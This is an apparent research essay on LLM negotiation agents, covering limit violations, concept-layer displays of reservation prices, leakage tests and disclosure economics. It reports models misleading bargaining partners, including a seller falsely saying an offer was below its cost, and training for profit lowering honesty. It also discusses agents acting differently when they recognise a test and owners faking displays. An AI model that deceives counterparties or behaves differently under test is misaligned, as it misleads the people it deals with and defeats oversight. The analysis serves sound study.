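Researchers who study bargaining between language models usually skip this calculation and tell each agent its limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon for up to ten rounds. They used a formula to draw each side's reservation price at random from a range based on the product's past prices, then wrote it into that side's instructions with a rule against accepting anything worse. Either side could quit for a payoff of 0, so each side's reservation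 price equaled the object's value to that side.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which a language model bargains with a simulated partner that follows fixed rules. The general framework treats the reservation value and the outside option as separate quantities, but the main test sets the outside option to 0. In an extension about buying goods for resale, the agent receives a set amount if it walks away.

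Other studies also assign the private facts. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the simulator draws three buyers' budgets, one each from a low, middle and high range, and the seller has to infer them from the conversation. All the buyers must open with a bid of about 25% to 30% of the list price, so the first bid does not reveal the buyer's budget. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tells the seller only how likely the buyer is to have high or low demand, and has the seller write down its private belief about the buyer at each turn.

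### How well agents keep to their own limits

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, and most models kept to their limits in nearly every negotiation. When a deal was possible, each model broke its limit less than 1% of the time. When no price could satisfy both sides, buyers broke their limits at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers between 0% and 2.3%.

The opponent made a large difference. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer and no acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The researchers suggest that o3's aggressive bargaining pushed weaker sellers into bad deals.

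Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them newer, in 1,800 negotiations each. Seven never committed a serious violation, meaning a price beyond the agent's limit, an offer outside the permitted range or an invalid move. The highest rate of serious violations was 2.06%. Only one model agreed to a deal when none was possible, and it did so in one of 600 such negotiations.

Training can make an agent more likely to violate its limit. Bergemann and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 to imitate another model's negotiations, then trained it with reinforcement learning as it bargained with GPT-4.1. The table shows how often it sold below its limit when no price could meet both sides' limits.

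| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| After imitation | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.00% | 6.50% |

The researchers trace the reversal to the reward. One part of it equalled the agent's share of the gain if the agent made an acceptable deal, and was zero if it walked away or sold below its limit. Since agreeing sometimes earned this part of the reward and walking away never did, training favoured agreement. The same reward did not have this effect on a 14-billion-parameter version, which broke its limit at most 0.25% of the time at every stage.

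A concept label taken from the instructions could misstate the limit the smaller model actually acts on. A score that copied the instructed limit would match this label every time, including in the 6.5% of cases where the model accepted less than the limit.

### How well agents infer the other side's limit

In the same experiments, some models bargained as if they were searching for the other side's limit. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price and then lowered its price quickly. It kept 88% of the gain from trade against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made large concessions as a buyer, but 68% against another copy of itself. The researchers interpret this as o3 using successive offers to find out how much each buyer would pay.

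TERMS-Bench measures such inferences more directly by asking the agent to estimate three hidden facts about its partner: its reservation value, its urgency and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. For the reservation value, the error is

$$\frac{|\text{estimate}-\text{true value}|}{\text{highest allowed price}-\text{lowest allowed price}}.$$

If prices can range from 0 to 100 and the true value is 81, an estimate of 71 has an error of 0.10. Zhang and colleagues averaged this error with the errors for urgency and stance. The average error ranged from 0.21 to 0.27 across the 13 models, and the stance estimates contributed the most to it. It did not fall over ten rounds of bargaining for any of the leading models.

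A small error on this scale can still make an estimate useless. In a version of the test based on real Amazon prices, the range of prices acceptable to both sides was typically only 1.3% as wide as the range of allowed prices, so an error of 0.013 would be as large as the whole acceptable range. A designer checking a reservation-price concept should compare its errors with the acceptable range, not with the full range of allowed prices.

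The researchers also gave the agents more information and compared their results with those of a bargaining policy calculated from the simulator's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to this reference policy when it received the best possible estimate of the partner's hidden facts given the negotiation so far. When it learned the true facts, it did better than the reference policy, which has to work from estimates. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either the estimate or the true facts.

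This suggests that an accurate display of the partner's reservation value could help a capable negotiator much more than better guesses from the conversation. But the agents learned the partner's urgency and stance at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reservation value alone.

### Where the labels would come from

Assigned limits would make convenient concept labels because the simulator already has the correct number for every agent in every negotiation and can generate as many training examples as needed. A designer could add a concept called "my reservation price" and penalise the encoder for the distance between its score and the assigned number. No published experiment appears to have done this. The task would be easy, since the encoder would only have to copy a number from the instructions.

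A limit is harder to label when the agent forms it itself. Suppose the buying agent's instructions give the owner's value of 100 and the cost of a search, but the agent has to estimate its chance of success from what it has seen of the market. Its limit of 81 then appears nowhere in the instructions, and the designer could calculate it only if she knew the agent's estimate. If she used her own estimate of 0.5 and the agent's was 0.8, her label would be 90, and the concept loss would push the score away from the agent's real limit.

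As with an assigned goal, the label would also be wrong if the agent had learned to pursue something else, such as closing a deal for its own sake.

The designer could measure the limit instead. In a simulator, she can copy the agent at a given moment and make a different final offer to each copy. If the agent accepts every price up to some point and refuses every price above it, she can find a whole-number limit between 0 and 100 with seven offers, by halving the remaining range each time. Labels made this way would describe what the agent does, whatever its reasons. But the limit can change whenever the agent learns something about the market, so she would have to measure it again in each new situation.

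### A display that reads 81

Even with a reservation-price concept, the agent may act on a different number. The following case is hypothetical.

The designers of a buying agent assume that a search succeeds 80% of the time, so they label its reservation price as 81. In this negotiation, the agent's input contains a message that the other shop is running low. Given that message, the chance of success is about 57%, and the agent would maximise its reward by accepting any price up to 88. But the concept loss keeps the reservation-price score $R$ close to 81.

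Joint training can satisfy both by putting the missing 7 into another score. Suppose the agent also has a concept for "the seller accepts cards", with a soft score $s$, and that the head accepts a final offer $x$ whenever

$$x\le R+100\,(s-0.90).$$

The seller accepts cards, and the encoder gives $s$ a value of 0.97, which correctly rounds to 1. The head accepts up to 81 + 100 × 0.07 = 88, but the display shows a reservation price of 81 and a seller who accepts cards.

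A seller who trusts the display will ask 81 and get 7 less than she could have. If she can't sell for less than 85, the result is worse, because she will conclude that no deal is possible even though any price between 85 and 88 would suit both sides. If the error went the other way, with a display of 88 and a real limit of 81, she might ask 88 and lose a sale that both wanted.

Rounding the card score before it reaches the head, and retraining the head, would remove this leak. But the reservation-price score has to represent a price, so the designers can't round it to 0 or 1. If the display shows 81 and the head receives 81.42, the decimals bypass the display. The display therefore has to show exactly the number the head receives.

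### Testing the display

Leakage is easier to detect with a reservation price because, once an agent's price is fixed, nothing else should affect whether it accepts a final offer. The search cost, the rival shop and the object's condition matter only because they help determine that price. A single score should therefore decide the answer, whereas a bird's species can depend on many concepts at once.

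The tester starts with copies of the agent in the same situation. She makes each copy a different final offer, from well below the displayed price to well above it, and records the highest one accepted. The offer must not change the agent's beliefs about the market, so she holds all the concept scores fixed while she varies the price. If the agent acts partly at random, she repeats each offer and looks for the price it accepts half the time. In the hypothetical case, she finds a limit of 88.

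She then sets the reservation-price score by hand to several values and repeats the offers at each one. The table gives four possible results.

| Limit with score at 70 | Limit with score at 81 | Limit with score at 90 | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 81 | 90 | The head uses the score as its limit in this situation |
| 77 | 88 | 97 | The head uses the score, but other information adds 7 |
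| 82.5 | 88 | 92.5 | The score has half its proper effect, and other information supplies the rest |
| 88 | 88 | 88 | The head ignores the score |

The last three agents all have a limit of 88 when the score is 81, so the tester has to try several scores to tell them apart. The hypothetical agent gives the second result. If she learned its real limit and changed its score from 81 to 88 to match, the agent would accept up to 95, so an accurate correction would again do harm.

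To find the source of the extra 7, she returns the reservation-price score to 81 and varies the other scores one at a time. When she lowers the card score from 0.97 to 0.90, the limit falls from 88 to 81. Both scores mean that the seller accepts cards, so the head is using the card score for something else. If the agent also has a residual of unnamed numbers, she can replace it with the residual from another negotiation. If the limit then changes, there is a bypass.

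If no single score has an effect but the limit still differs from the display, she has to vary the scores in combination.

She can also record the difference between the displayed price and the measured limit over many negotiations, and train a probe (a simple classifier or regression) to predict it from the other scores. If those scores predict the difference better than the concepts' true values do, they contain the hidden information. A successful probe doesn't prove that the head uses this information, and the information may be present even if the probe fails, so she also has to change the scores.

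These steps test only the head. To test the encoder too, the tester could leave the scores unchanged and give the agent evidence that lowers its chance of a successful search from 0.8 to 0.5. Both the display and the measured limit should then rise from 81 to 90. If only the limit rises, the display does not reflect the agent's beliefs. If only the display rises, the agent is not acting on the displayed number.

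### What a passed test leaves open

An agent that passes every step might still use the reservation-price score only for ordinary purchases and rely on another score for unusually expensive ones. Testing every combination of the other scores soon becomes impractical. With 20 other yes-or-no scores, there are more than a million combinations, and each must be tested with several offers at several values of the reservation-price score.

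A tester can sample situations instead. If she finds no discrepancies in 300 randomly chosen negotiations, she can be about 95% confident that the true discrepancy rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% she would find none only about 5% of the time. But this holds only if later negotiations resemble the ones she sampled.

The results for GPT-4.1 show how much that condition matters, although they concern a limit assigned in written instructions, not a concept score. Bergemann and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sell to five models, in 200 negotiations each, where no deal was possible. Their averages imply that it never broke its limit in the 800 negotiations with four of the buyers, one of which was another copy of GPT-4.1. Against o3, it broke its limit in 23 of 200. By the same reasoning as above, a tester who had seen only the 800 negotiations with the other buyers would have put the rate below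 0.4%.

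## What a bargaining partner could trust, and why an agent might disclose

The testers imagined so far had no stake in the result. In a real negotiation, the owner of a buying agent could profit from a false reading, and would usually choose the agent's concepts, labels and training. In the earlier example, an agent that would pay 88 displayed 81 by accident, but an owner could produce the same error on purpose to save 7. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) describes how attackers can plant hidden manipulation in a concept bottleneck model. The risk of deception also hurts owners whose displays are accurate, because a seller who can't tell a true 81 from a false one may ignore both.

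### Cheap talk and evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the sender can send it whether or not it is true. "I can't pay more than 60" is cheap talk. With verifiable disclosure, only someone for whom a message is true can send it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, follow the standard model, in which a person whose true value is $\theta$ can send any message $m$ from

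$$M(\theta)=\{m:\theta\in m\},$$

where each message is a set of possible values. A buyer with a value of 60 can prove that it is exactly 60 or that it lies between 50 and 70, or he can reveal nothing. He can't prove that it lies between 80 and 100. He can't lie, but he can be vague.

Cheap talk between language models can mislead a bargaining partner. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. The seller rejected an offer of 25 as "below my cost", although it had written in its private notes that 25 would bring a profit. The buyer then estimated in its own notes that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. It raised its offer to 26, but the seller refused and they made no deal. The researchers don't claim that the false statement caused the failure,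 but a buyer who could verify the cost would have known that 26 was profitable for the seller.

If an agent that would pay 100 could also display a reservation price of 60, then a displayed price of 60 is no better evidence of the agent's limit than an unverified claim.

### What a seller would have to verify

A seller can treat the display as evidence only if she knows that the network she inspects is the one that will bargain, that its head receives only the displayed scores, and that the scores measure what they are named for. She also needs to know that all of this stays true when more money is at stake. Leakage affects these requirements differently.

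Even a perfectly leak-free concept layer would not stop an owner from showing one network and deploying another, or from adding a small program that raises every limit by 7 after the network has computed it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, name this as an obstacle for any agents that share their source code, since each must show that the shared code governs its behaviour. Comparing digital fingerprints of the inspected and deployed networks would expose a substitution but not the added program.

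An owner can also mislead a seller when the network it shows is the one that will bargain. Suppose training is partly random, and one in ten agents willing to pay 100 ends up displaying 60. An owner who privately trains 20 such agents has an 88% chance of getting at least one that displays 60, and can then deploy that one. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selecting results, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than with full commitment. The paper is about experiments in general, but by analogy an owner might benefit from proving that it trained only one agent.

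The requirement that the head receive only the displayed scores is easier to check, because someone with the network's code can trace every number that enters the head. This check would reveal a bypass but not leakage. The agent that displayed 81 would pass it and still mislead the seller, because the missing 7 was in the displayed score for "the seller accepts cards".

Leakage undermines the requirement that scores measure what their names describe. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of models that learn from concept labels. If a seller may test copies of the agent with final offers, she can expose a false reservation price, but she also learns the real limit and no longer needs the display. The display is most useful if an independent tester has already checked it in many other negotiations, so that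 the seller can rely on it without running the test herself.

The agent might still behave differently when the stakes rise. DiGiovanni and Clifton designed programs that simulate one another before acting. They hide from each program how deep in the simulation it is, because a program that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game. A buying agent that could distinguish tests from real purchases might do something similar. Its head could use an openly named concept such as "the price is above 1,000", even without leakage. With leakage, any score could carry the signal under an unrelated name. Without leakage or a bypass, the agent could respond only to the listed concepts, so a tester would know which conditions to vary.

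### A perfect reading can leave the buyer with nothing

Even if a seller could verify everything, the buyer's owner might not want her to. Suppose the object is again worth nothing to the seller, but the buyer is now equally likely to value it at 60 or 100. If she asks 60, she always sells and earns 60, whereas if she asks 100, she sells half the time and earns 50 on average, so she asks 60. A buyer who values the object at 60 gains nothing and one who values it at 100 gains 40, so the buyer's average gain is 20.

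If the seller can read the buyer's value perfectly, she charges 60 or 100 accordingly. Every deal still closes, but her average earnings rise to 80 and the buyer keeps nothing. The reading creates no value and only moves an average of 20 from the buyer to the seller. At the original odds of 0.3 and 0.7, it would at least have allowed the failed deals to close.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people who can prove what they know will reveal it voluntarily. Suppose used cars are worth 60, 80 or 100 with equal probability, and each seller can prove what her car is worth. If nobody proves anything, buyers pay the average of 80. The owner of a car worth 100 therefore gains by proving it. Buyers then know that a silent seller's car is worth 60 or 80, so they offer 70, and the owner of a car worth 80 proves it too. Buyers can now infer that any seller who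 stays silent has a car worth 60. Economists call this process unravelling.

It requires that someone in every silent group strictly gains by proving the truth. Ali and colleagues point out that a buyer who faces a take-it-or-leave-it price doesn't gain by doing so. A buyer who proves a value of 60 pays 60 and one who proves 100 pays 100, so neither gets any surplus. In the equal-odds example, both can stay silent while the seller continues to ask 60.

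But having the option to disclose can hurt buyers. Suppose the seller assumes that every silent buyer values the object at 100, and charges silent buyers that price. A low-value buyer then loses nothing by proving his value, since he gains nothing either way. If all low-value buyers do so, the seller's assumption is correct and the buyer's average gain falls from 20 to 0. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) describes an equilibrium like this, where voluntary disclosure harms consumers and benefits the seller. The paper connects the same worry to a 2008 US law that bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Without the law, people who were free to share good results might in practice have had to share all their results.

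Unravelling can also stop if disclosure is costly, if the other side is naive about silence, or if the other side doesn't know whether there is any evidence to disclose. The last condition would be common as long as many buying agents had no concept layer, so a seller couldn't treat an agent's silence as an admission.

### Revealing a range instead of a number

A buyer may do better by revealing only part of what he knows. Suppose his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If he discloses nothing, the seller's best price is 50, so a buyer with a value of 40 gets nothing. Proving that his value is exactly 40 doesn't help, because the seller then asks 40. But if he proves only that it lies between 25 and 50, her best price is 25 and he keeps 15. Buyers with values above 50 can't prove this, so they still pay 50. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* finds that no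 consumer gains when consumers can reveal only everything or nothing, but that some can gain from richer evidence.

Ali and colleagues prove more generally that, under conditions that ordinary pricing meets, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any outcome a designer could achieve by choosing in advance what the seller learns. These outcomes include very good and very bad ones for the buyer, and the theorem doesn't predict which will occur. It also requires that no single value be very likely, which rules out the buyer with only two possible values.

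With two values, a designer can do something that voluntary disclosure can't. At the original odds, a display could show "60" for every low-value buyer and for 9 out of 14 high-value buyers, and "100" for the rest. A buyer whose display shows "60" then has a 60% chance of valuing the object at 100. At those odds, the seller earns 60 on average whether she asks 60 or 100. If she asks 60, every deal closes. Her average earnings stay at 70, and the buyers keep the 18 that failed deals used to waste. (Showing "60" for slightly fewer high-value buyers would make her strictly prefer to ask 60.)

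High-value buyers couldn't produce this arrangement by choosing their own messages, because they would all choose the message that brings the lower price. Ali and colleagues show that in such a case the buyer's gain from voluntary disclosure must be zero. Someone has to fix the rule for the display before the buyer learns his value. A concept layer could serve this purpose if the seller could verify the rule.

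Leakage can harm the agent's owner as well as the seller. Suppose an agent displays a soft score for "value between 25 and 50", and the score is 0.91 when the value is 26 and 0.97 when it is 49. A seller who has learned to decode the score can charge each buyer nearly the full amount the item is worth to that buyer. Rounding the displayed score would prevent this, but the agent's head still needs the exact value to decide what to pay, so the seller would no longer see everything the head receives. An independent tester could avoid this conflict by inspecting the whole network and telling the seller only the range.

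### Disclosing only to a partner who has made a commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which inspection reveals too much. One country offers to divide territory with another, and the two go to war if the second country refuses the offer. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack while both places are equally likely. Inspectors who could confirm that the army is strong would also discover the weak point. The second country therefore refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a second country with a strong army ends up at war.

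Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The second country's device could admit the inspectors only if the first country's device was committed not to attack the weak point.

The seller and buyer could use the same idea. Suppose that at the original odds, the seller's program commits to charging 55 to a buyer with a verified value of 60 and 85 to a buyer with a verified value of 100. The buyer's program reveals his value only if it finds this commitment. Every deal then closes, and the seller earns 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 85 = 76 on average, up from 70. The low-value buyer gains 5 and the high-value buyer gains 15, whereas before neither gained anything. The arrangement requires verification, since a high-value buyer would otherwise claim the lower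 price. It also requires that some deals would otherwise fail. With equal odds every deal already closes, so no pricing rule can make the seller better off without making the buyer worse off on average.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others jointly punished it without revealing their private information to it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones that meet this minimum. The result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because their buyers and sellers could lie about their values and needed a reason not to.

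Two programs that each wait to see whether the other will disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise simulate the other and disclose only if it does too. This leaves the programs slightly exploitable. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a player who deviates can gain at most

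$$\delta=u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2}-1\right).$$

With a highest payoff of 100 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is about 2.

The researchers present this as an ideal, since no current AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. An agent that shares its code may also reveal its private information before the other side has revealed anything. They suggest separating the code for private information from the code for strategy, or placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other and report only what both agents' devices permit. Giving the reservation price its own concept might help separate it from strategy, but only if other scores didn't leak it. Hammond and colleagues also list privacy-preserving monitoring and mutual transparency as research directions for agents that need to trust one another.

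### What language models do with disclosed values

In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave language models true information about each other's limits by writing it into the prompts, so nobody inspected a network and no agent had reason to doubt what it was told. The experiments are therefore evidence about what agents do with an accurate reading, but they don't test whether a concept layer could provide one.

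Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average. The researchers always drew reservation prices that allowed a deal, and the models reached one at least 97.5% of the time. Each model played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions. An agent that didn't know the other side's reservation price knew only the range it was drawn from. The table gives the buyer's average share of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

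| Model | Both know both prices | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

In every model, the less informed side got the larger share of the gain. The buyer kept about a third when it knew the seller's limit, and well over half when only the seller knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that bargaining theory predicts the opposite. They suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it.

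GPT-5.2 also rated the agents' messages from 0 to 4 on several scales. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both prices, its honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The other side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. So the informed agents misled their partners without getting better deals. GPT-5.2 was the only judge and also one of the tested models, and the researchers use words such as "lying" metaphorically.

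Training for profit made the informed side much more effective. The researchers trained the smaller model Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew both prices, using its share of the gain as the reward. That share rose by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. When they trained it as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72, and under one method the average price was above the buyer's reservation price. The results from untrained models therefore don't show that an owner can safely reveal a limit.

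Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, also mostly against copies of themselves. In their bargaining game, two agents took turns making offers, and the last message could only accept or reject. Each agent knew its own value or cost. In one condition, it also learned whether a profitable deal existed, and in another it learned the other side's exact value or cost. The researchers used 15 pairs of values and costs that allowed a deal, varied which side started, and set limits of two, four and six messages.

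With only two messages, the first agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the equal-odds example. Here the results match the theory, and knowing the buyer's limit helped sellers mainly when they moved first. When GPT-5.1 sellers moved first, their share of the gain rose from 68.8% when they knew only that a deal existed to 97.3% when both sides knew both numbers. When they moved second, it fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Giving exact numbers to the seller alone raised sellers' average gain in all ten models when the seller moved first, but in only one when the buyer did. This comparison isn't exact, because in the one-sided version the buyer no longer learned whether a deal existed.

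Longer negotiations usually produced more even deals. Erdogan and colleagues scored a price $p$, for a buyer's value $v$ and a seller's cost $c$, as

$$W=\frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}.$$

An even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36, and a failed deal scores 0. With six messages, exact numbers improved the average score for seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, whose score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though it reached a deal in every negotiation, up from 80%, because the side that moved first took most of the gain.

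Exact information could also prevent deals. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price and could not revise it. When the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew every value and cost, it achieved 64.1%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and profitable pairs failed to trade. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models. In a smaller test with four models, giving exact numbers to only one side gave that side a larger share of the gains.

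These results favour giving an exact reading to someone other than the opponent. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in a game where two agents trade goods they value differently. A third copy of the model received both sides' exact values and proposed a trade that each side could accept or reject. For all four models tested, this mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. Agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only which goods the other side preferred than when they knew its exact values. But the mediator also had different instructions from the negotiators, including to maximise the total gain, so its success can't be due only to who received the information.
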